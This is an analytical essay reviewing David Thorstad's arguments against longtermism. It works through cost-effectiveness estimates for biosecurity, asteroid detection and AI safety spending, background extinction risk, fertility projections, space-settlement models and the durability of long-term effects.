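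The working paper prints $5.00 where the table has $0.50. The formula gives $5.00 only if the biological risk is 0.05%, so either the cost or the risk is wrong by a factor of ten. If the risk is the misprint, the upper figures for Model 1 in the last three columns should also be ten times higher. The paper also prints $13 where the table has $25. A cost of $13 would require a biological risk of 2% when the total risk is 1%, but a footnote caps the biological risk at 1% in such cases.

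Thorstad takes GiveWell's estimates to imply that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. He considers this benchmark generous to longtermists because it ignores the long-term benefits of better health. If total risk is 20% and an intervention reduces risk only in this century, all three models give a higher cost per year of life than the benchmark. Model 3's cost is at least 350 times higher, although part of its range would still meet a government's standard for cost-effectiveness.

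But someone who puts the total risk at 20% largely because of engineered pandemics and AI would probably not use Model 3, in which biology contributes only a hundredth of a percentage point. With a biological risk of 2%, the top of Model 1's range, the programme costs $250 per year of life, or two and a half times the benchmark. The models' estimates of biological risk differ by a factor of more than 10,000, so the choice between them matters more than the correction for background risk.

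Ord also defends the original L. A million years is about the lifespan of a typical species, and he thinks it would be more contentious to assume that the risk stays high. (Another commenter asked why, and called this the heart of the disagreement.) If humanity has even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus, that chance alone contributes an expected 1.25 million years. Ord would have preferred the criticism that such averages come mostly from very unlikely, very long futures, and that perhaps people should not compare projects by their averages at all.

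He was also more interested in a problem that Thorstad mentions only in a footnote. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate N and L separately, but futures with frequent catastrophes are also short. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one where N is 1% and L is 10¹⁴, and another where N is 0.01% and L is 10¹⁶. The expected loss per century is 10¹² years of life in both. Averaging N and L separately and then multiplying the averages gives about 2.5 × 10¹³, which is 25 times too high.

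If the risk does stay high, Ord says, the benefit of reducing it falls from "overwhelming" to "large", and approaches the benefit to people who are already alive. Some people argue that this benefit alone is enough to justify the spending. Suppose a catastrophe would take thirty years of life from each of the eight billion people now living. Counting only those years, the biosecurity programme would save a year of life for about $5,000 if the biological risk is 2%, which most rich governments would consider cheap. At Model 3's upper figure of 0.014%, it would cost about $740,000. These sums leave out smaller pandemics, which the same spending might also prevent. The benefit to people now alive does not depend on the forecasts of risk and population in later centuries that Thorstad disputes here.

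### How many people will there be?

To estimate how many people might ever live, longtermists often multiply the number that a region could support by the time humanity might spend there. Greaves and MacAskill get 10¹⁴ lives for the Earth, 10²⁷ for the solar system and 10³⁶ for the Milky Way. A constant extinction risk of 20% per century reduces these to 4 × 10¹⁰, 4 × 10¹⁹ and 4 × 10²⁵, if people fill each region from the start. The last two figures are still vast, so background risk alone does not refute the larger estimates. Those estimates also depend on whether people will fill all that space.

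Thorstad argues that carrying capacity is a poor guide to future population. The Earth could already feed many more people than it does, but as countries grow richer, people choose to have fewer children. Women worldwide had over five children on average in 1965 and have about 2.3 now. In 2022 the figure was 1.8 in the United States, 1.3 in Italy and 1.1 in South Korea. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100, at no more than 11 or 12 billion, and then to shrink.

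Mike Geruso and Dean Spears carried this trend forward and projected that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills humanity off. At that rate each generation is about four-fifths the size of the one before, so if four billion people are born in the next generation, the total is roughly 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + … = 20 billion. Raising fertility to 1.8 brings the total only to about thirty billion. In MacAskill's drawing of the future, where each stick figure stands for ten billion people, these totals amount to two or three figures, compared with the five million he allowed for.

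If so few people are still to come, other work matters more. Thorstad cites Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who find that a war or famine in the coming decades could reduce the number of future people by an amount within one or two orders of magnitude of the loss from extinction. Raising the birth rate might matter more than preventing extinction.

Fertility may not stay low, however, because groups that have many children could make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size, and that the process would take many centuries. These are good reasons not to expect a recovery soon, but they are weaker when applied to a future of millions of years. Over that time, as the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote under Mathers's forum question, selection will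 probably raise fertility at some point unless something actively prevents it. Ord likewise thinks capacity is a rough guide to the long run, but probably a better one than extending present trends for millions of years.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that the projection hardly matters to an expected value calculation. If there is a 1% chance that people will try to create as large a population as they can, the estimate loses only two orders of magnitude. MacAskill's 5 × 10¹⁶ lives become 5 × 10¹⁴ expected lives, and the thirty billion lives in the likelier future are negligible by comparison. The low projection would supply most of the expected lives only if the chance of MacAskill's future were less than about one in 1.7 million. Thorstad acknowledges that the demographers may be wrong, and he rewrote part of his section on population after audiences pressed him about uncertainty. But he still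 counts this loss towards the total in his strategy of shedding zeroes.

A constant risk of 20% reduces MacAskill's figure by about six orders of magnitude, and so does permanently low fertility. Together they leave something like ten billion lives, rather than reducing the figure by twelve orders of magnitude, because either one already confines most of humanity's future to the next few centuries. Probabilities can multiply, though. If a vast future requires both lasting safety and a huge population, and each has an independent 1% chance, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. The two may well not be independent, since a technology able to make civilisation safe might also make it easy to expand.

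Thorstad then tries a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that is much more favorable to longtermism. It compares two ways to spend a million dollars. One is certain to give people 10,000 extra years of healthy life now. The other makes humanity slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years, after which it spreads through space in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light and gains value from every star it reaches. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the speed s, so if r is the annual risk of extinction, the expected value of settlement is roughly proportional to s³/r⁴. Tarsney finds that the long-term option has the higher expected value if the risk is below 1.34% per century.

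In this model the settlers never pause. Thorstad thinks they would stay on a new planet until it became crowded, and he allows a thousand years for that. With stars about five light years apart, humanity then expands at 0.005 times the speed of light, twenty times more slowly than Tarsney assumed. The value of settlement falls by a factor of 20³, or 8,000. Because the risk enters as a fourth power, a risk between nine and ten times lower makes up for this, and the break-even point moves to 0.145% per century. At Tarsney's old break-even point, the short-term option is now about 5,000 times better. (The working paper gives 500, which does not fit the formula.)

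So if the risk is around 1% per century, a modest change in how people settle space can reverse the comparison, but it doesn't change the result for people who expect the risk to fall much further. Ord's estimate for natural risks alone, 0.01% per century, is well below even the stricter threshold. Tarsney concluded that the case for longtermism "looks robust" for people who maximise expected value and do not mind relying on minuscule probabilities. For others, he thinks, it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious.

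Digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers, would not be subject to human fertility trends. Thorstad leaves them out of his population estimates because it is unclear whether they are possible, whether anyone will create them, and how much their lives would be worth. But he concedes that they could support the longtermist case, since a digital population designed to value expansion would be much more likely than humans to approach its maximum size. Greenblatt notes that some people already want to create vast numbers of digital minds and that no group clearly opposes it. Bentham's Bulldog adds that a civilisation with many happy digital minds could produce enormous value even if it destroyed itself after 10,000 years, which would also answer the objection from background risk.

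This is probably the best reply to Thorstad's argument about population, but no record of past trends supports it the way birth statistics support the low projections. It also changes what longtermists should work on. Thorstad notes that those who accept it may have to put the safety of digital populations ahead of the safety and well-being of future humans, and he leaves readers to judge that implication.

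### Missing estimates

Thorstad can examine Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures because they published their calculation. In a July 2023 blog post, he complained that effective altruists had become less interested in providing such calculations. Some had once dismissed political action because it lacked a detailed cost-effectiveness analysis, but now promoted longtermist projects that also lacked one. He asked whether they had found new arguments against such analysis, and suggested that if they had not, critics might suspect the explanation was "sociological rather than philosophical".

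In *The value of cost-effectiveness analysis*, the Forum user smountjoy admitted to changing sides in this way after reconsidering the arguments, but agreed that the situation "smells like motivated reasoning". The same post recounts a more practical explanation from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who started with a narrow focus because that was what he could manage at the time and broadened it as he learned more.

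People were still making the complaint in 2025. In May, Vasco Grilo wrote under Mathers's question that he knew of no model showing how lower near-term extinction risk raises the chance of reaching lasting safety. In December, a commenter told Bentham's Bulldog that virtually no serious expected value calculation for a longtermist project dealt well with the complications Thorstad raises. Two people's impressions are weak evidence about a whole field, and Muñoz Morán's twenty scenarios do model the benefits of lower risk in detail, but they assume the size of the reduction and omit its cost.

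Millett and Snyder-Beattie did include a cost, but they assumed that $250 billion would buy a 1% cut. Every figure in the table would be about ten times lower if it bought a 10% cut, and ten times higher if it bought 0.1%. With a 10% cut and a total risk of 20%, the best case for Model 1 would be $25 per year of life, which comfortably beats global health. Grilo suspects that the easiest way to lower the risk in a given year is to postpone extinction to the next one. If so, even a real reduction might do little for the distant future.

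## Can people today predictably improve the far future?

Anyone who wants to improve the far future, by preventing extinction or otherwise, needs to know of an action that could do it and have reason to think that it will do more good than harm and that the good will last. Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that few decisions meet these conditions.

Thorstad challenges the claim that the best option is one whose expected long-term benefits exceed the short-term effects of every alternative. Longtermists first made this claim about philanthropy. Nick Beckstead has extended it to global health, and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that even the choice of a topic for dinner conversation should serve goals connected with the far future. Thorstad thinks the claim may be true of some decisions but is false of many.

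### Do effects last?

Economists have looked for past events whose effects persisted for generations, and have found surprisingly few. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but half a century later the most heavily bombed areas did not differ significantly from the least bombed in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some events may have had more lasting effects. The slave trade may have reduced trust and prosperity in the African regions it hit hardest, and the plough may have changed how men and women divide work. But other researchers dispute many of these findings, and in most such cases the immediate effects were about as important as the later ones.

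Thorstad concludes that the probability of a long-term effect usually falls quickly as the effect gets larger. If an action's effects follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than fifty lives is below one in a million, and vast effects add almost nothing to the expected value. He does not claim that a normal distribution always fits, and the expected value depends heavily on which distribution does. If an effect ten times larger were only ten times less likely, every order of magnitude would add the same amount to the expected value. Historical evidence can show that large, lasting effects are rare, but it is little help in estimating how rare the very largest are.

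### Will they be good?

Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, but it is still very hard to say whether the change was for the better. Thorstad argues that when people know little about an action's long-term effects, they should consider good and bad effects about equally likely, so the two largely cancel out in the action's expected value.

A forecast might favor one direction, but an unreliable forecast should not change anyone's mind much. Thorstad illustrates this with a model by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. If your initial uncertainty about an effect has variance σ², centered on zero, and the error in a forecast has variance τ², a forecast of s should lead you to expect only

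s / (1 + τ²/σ²).

Suppose you initially expect an action to save no lives, with a standard deviation of ten lives, and then see a forecast that it will save a million, with a standard error of a million. You should then expect it to save 0.0001 of a life. But if your initial standard deviation was also a million lives, you should expect it to save 500,000. The formula reduces large forecasts to almost nothing only if you had already almost ruled out large effects.

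Forecasts about the far future are probably very unreliable. The few studies that have checked forecasts made 20 or 30 years ahead found good accuracy in some fields and poor accuracy in others. Thorstad knows of none that test forecasts over centuries, outside a few narrow areas of science. Most experts decline to make such long-range forecasts, and risk analysts who advise on very long-term dangers increasingly plan for a range of possibilities without assigning probabilities. A longtermist also has to forecast value as a whole, which is harder than forecasting one quantity. It is fairly easy to predict how many malaria deaths a supply of bed nets will prevent, but the nets also affect population, economic growth and what governments provide.

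### Do people know what to do?

Beckstead has suggested that the long-term benefits of preventing childhood blindness, such as faster economic development, may outweigh the benefit to the children. Thorstad replies that there may well be seventeen children somewhere whose treatment, on particular days, would greatly improve the course of history. But a donor choosing between half a dozen charities with $5,000 has no idea who those children are, so the possibility that they exist does not help the donor decide.

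Greaves and MacAskill (2021) answer in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that society could fund research into better options, or save its money until one appears. A critic would then have to show that no good option exists and that none is likely to appear. This reply is strong if research has a fair chance of success, although the value of funding that research still depends on somebody finding an option and later decision-makers using it.

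### Asteroids

Thorstad grants that all the conditions may have held in the 1990s, when the US Congress funded the Spaceguard Survey. Astronomers mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for about $70 million. They already knew how to find them and could predict their orbits far ahead, and the benefit could last a very long time if humanity avoids extinction.

He puts the cost at about $7 per expected life saved, assuming 10¹³ future lives, one large impact every 6,000 centuries, and a one in a million chance that an undetected impact would kill everyone. But the $7 figure leaves out the 1 in 6,000 chance of an impact in a given century. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000, several times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. The exception therefore holds only if the future contains more than 10¹³ lives or an impact is more likely to kill everyone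 than he assumes.

Greaves and MacAskill consider asteroids more than ten kilometres across. They assume that an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction and that a warning would reduce that chance by a twentieth. The table converts their results into dollars per life. Its last row extends these results by applying Thorstad's Simple Model, with a constant risk of 20% and ten billion lives per century. By their figures, bed nets save a life for $4,000.

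| Expected future lives | Spaceguard Survey | Finding the remaining large asteroids | $1 billion on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | under 1 cent | under 1 cent | under 1 cent |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 20 cents | $330 | under 1 cent |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | $2,000 | $3.3 million | $1 |
| 5 × 10¹⁰ (risk of 20% per century) | $4 million | $6.7 billion | $2,000 |

The fourteen cents that Thorstad quotes from Greaves and MacAskill is close to the twenty cents in the second row. At a constant risk of 20%, even the survey looks like a poor investment. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that pessimism weakens his exception.

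Longtermists can reply that they need only one such action. The 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* describes a hypothetical philanthropist, Shivani, who can give her money to anything. If a single option promises far more long-term good than any alternative promises in the short term, her best choice must be that option or something nearly as good for the far future, no matter how many other options fail. This is a good answer to an argument that merely counts decisions, at least for donors who can choose as freely as Shivani.

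But the option has to be available now. Astronomers have already done most of the cheap work on asteroids, and finding the remaining ones is more cost-effective than distributing bed nets only if the future population is very large. Donors who want to spend more must turn to dangers such as AI and engineered pandemics, where they do not have centuries of astronomy to help them predict the risk.

The size of the advantage also determines how many everyday choices longtermism applies to. In a passage that Thorstad discusses, Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* considers whether astronomical stakes would make even the choice of a breakfast cereal depend mainly on the far future, since someone could buy a cheaper one and donate the savings to prevent extinction. The stakes probably would have this effect if preventing extinction is ten or twenty orders of magnitude better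 than anything else, but the argument is much less plausible if the difference is only a few orders of magnitude.

### A billion dollars for AI safety

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. They multiply a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century by a 1% chance that the money would prevent it. The 0.1% is cautious compared with the surveys they cite. The median answer was 5% both among 352 AI researchers and at a conference on global catastrophic risks. They cite no study for the 1% and write that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide such estimates.

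Most of the dispute about AI is about that 1%. As the table shows, the spending would save lives at half the cost of bed nets even if humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction in every century. Someone who thought AI accounted for half of that risk would put the cost at $20 per life. But if the money prevented only one catastrophe in 100,000, the cost per life would be $2 million, or $20,000 for someone who attributed half the risk to AI. So a critic has to argue that the money would achieve much less than estimated, because a short future is not enough to defeat the estimate.

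Thorstad argues that AI is a large, rich industry that even wealthy donors may struggle to influence, and that trying may do harm. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI in the hope of making the industry more careful. Many longtermists now doubt that the company has been a strong advocate for safety, and the longtermists on its board lost their seats after a dispute in late 2023. The money may have helped build the systems that the donors feared. Lobbying for US limits on chip exports to China may also have worsened relations between the two countries. These examples show that even when a danger is well known, it can be uncertain whether an attempt to reduce it will help or do harm. They are less relevant to technical safety research, which does not require donors to fund a company that builds AI.

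### A dilemma

*High risk, low reward* argues more generally that longtermists who are optimistic about the future will find it harder to identify ways of improving it, while pessimists have less reason to preserve it. Thorstad argues that if extinction risk is high, another catastrophe will probably occur even if people prevent one, and if the risk is low, people will struggle to find a catastrophe to prevent.

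The time of perils hypothesis avoids both problems because it combines a high risk now with a low one later. Low risks are also not always hard to reduce. They are hard to reduce when nobody knows where they will come from, which may be true of engineered pandemics and AI. But astronomers know exactly how to look for a ten-kilometre asteroid, even though the remaining risk of one hitting Earth in the next hundred years is only about 1 in 150 million.

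### Later generations

Even if a project succeeds, the far future still depends on what later generations do. Thorstad describes keeping risk low over long periods as a coordination problem between generations. Each generation would have to make sacrifices mainly for the benefit of later ones, but people are impatient and only somewhat altruistic, and no generation can do much to punish its successors for being careless. He calculates that if the present generation runs a 10% risk, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

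Averaging risk across centuries makes a single bad century look worse than it is. At a risk of one in a million per century, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting a million centuries. Raising the risk in the first century to 10% lowers that chance only to 33%. Repeated lapses lower it much more. If one century in every hundred carried a 10% risk and the others carried none, humanity's chance of lasting even a million years (10,000 centuries) would be about 1 in 38,000.

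People today might try to prevent such lapses by creating institutions that their descendants could not easily abolish. Thorstad asks whether it would be right to bind people who had no say. It might also be unwise, since the institutions would preserve any mistakes their founders made.

Thorstad also raises the problem of "cluelessness", the philosophers' term for the difficulty of telling whether an action will make the distant future better or worse. Many longtermists hope to escape it by working to prevent extinction, because they can identify a danger today and be fairly confident that survival is good. Thorstad replies that if earlier calculations missed three important factors (cumulative risk, background risk and population trends), they have probably missed others. This is a good reason to be less sure of the estimates, but not to lower them further, because an overlooked factor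 could also raise them, as digital minds or a burst of growth would.

### Making the future better instead of longer

Some longtermists put more weight on trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is that comes from something other than preventing extinction. According to the Forum post *Past and future trajectory changes*, such a change must last extremely long, matter morally, and be one that would not have happened a little later anyway.

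William MacAskill makes the case for this kind of work in his essay series *Better Futures* (2025). He argues that the value of the future depends both on whether humanity survives and on how well things go if it does, and that people may be neglecting the second. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but survivors would achieve only a fifth of what they could. The future is then worth 16% of the best possible outcome. Ending all risk of extinction would raise this to 20%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%. These figures measure how much the future could improve, but not how easily anyone could improve it.

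MacAskill thinks some effects could last because decisions about governing AI, or the first rules for settling space, may shape everything that follows. Greaves and MacAskill had already described how this might happen if an authoritarian country built superintelligent AI first. The country might use it to rule the world, and its leader could then hand power to an AI with the same goals, which would never die and could suppress every rebellion. Preventing this would improve the lives of people who will exist anyway, so its value does not depend on the disputed claim that creating more happy people makes the world better.

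Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* suggests that uncertainty about how long the future will last should also lower the value of other attempts to improve it. In an extension of the paper's Simple Model, where v is the value of one century and r is a constant risk per century, making every future century 1% better is worth 0.01v(1 − r)/r. That is 0.04v if the risk is 20% and about 10v if it is 0.1%. At the lower risk, the permanent 1% improvement is therefore worth about a hundred times as much as a 10% cut in this century's risk, which the Simple Model values at 0.1v.

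Now suppose the improvement also has a 10% chance of being undone each century. At a risk of 0.1%, its value falls from 10v to about 0.09v. If the chance of being undone is 1% instead, its value is 0.9v. However long humanity lasts, an improvement's value is limited by how long the improvement itself lasts. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, similarly allows for events that cancel the effect of an action.

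A 10% chance per century is optimistic by the standards of most institutions. Greaves and MacAskill suggest 2% a year as a cautiously high failure rate for a well-designed public fund, and at that rate 87% of funds would fail within a century. They also cite examples that lasted, including a school in Canterbury founded in 597 and the money Benjamin Franklin left to Boston and Philadelphia, which paid out after two hundred years. But neither involved rules that rivals had strong reasons to overturn.

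Superintelligent AI could make institutions far more durable than any in history, so the historical record is weak evidence against MacAskill's view. Choosing the right thing to preserve would then matter much more. Preventing a permanent dictatorship is clearly good, but it is much harder to say which rules for space would still be good in ten thousand years, or whether the people who eventually settle there would keep them.

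### If the risk is lower than longtermists think

In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2024) describes his blog as an attempt to use academic research to improve the effective altruism movement. In one series, "Exaggerating the Risks", he argues that prominent estimates of near-term existential risk are too high. This argument is in tension with his growth models, in which lower risk makes prevention more valuable. Reducing the estimate from 20% per century to 2% raises the value of a 10% cut in risk from 0.5v to 5v with linear growth, and from 4.5v to 495v with quadratic growth.

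Thorstad notes that a lower risk may also be harder to reduce. But the lower estimate would weaken the case for the 10% cut only if the cut became more than ten times as expensive with linear growth, or more than 110 times with quadratic growth. He can still use his dilemma to argue that prevention is disappointing at either level of risk. However, anyone adding up lost orders of magnitude has to choose one level first, rather than count the full loss from both.

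Both criticisms would apply together if the risk were low now and high later. If the risk is 2% this century and 20% in every later century, and value stays constant, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth only 0.01v. To defend that forecast, Thorstad would need a reason to expect the risk to grow. He could argue that technology will become more powerful, but that would extend the pessimists' argument for a high risk today, which he disputes on his blog.
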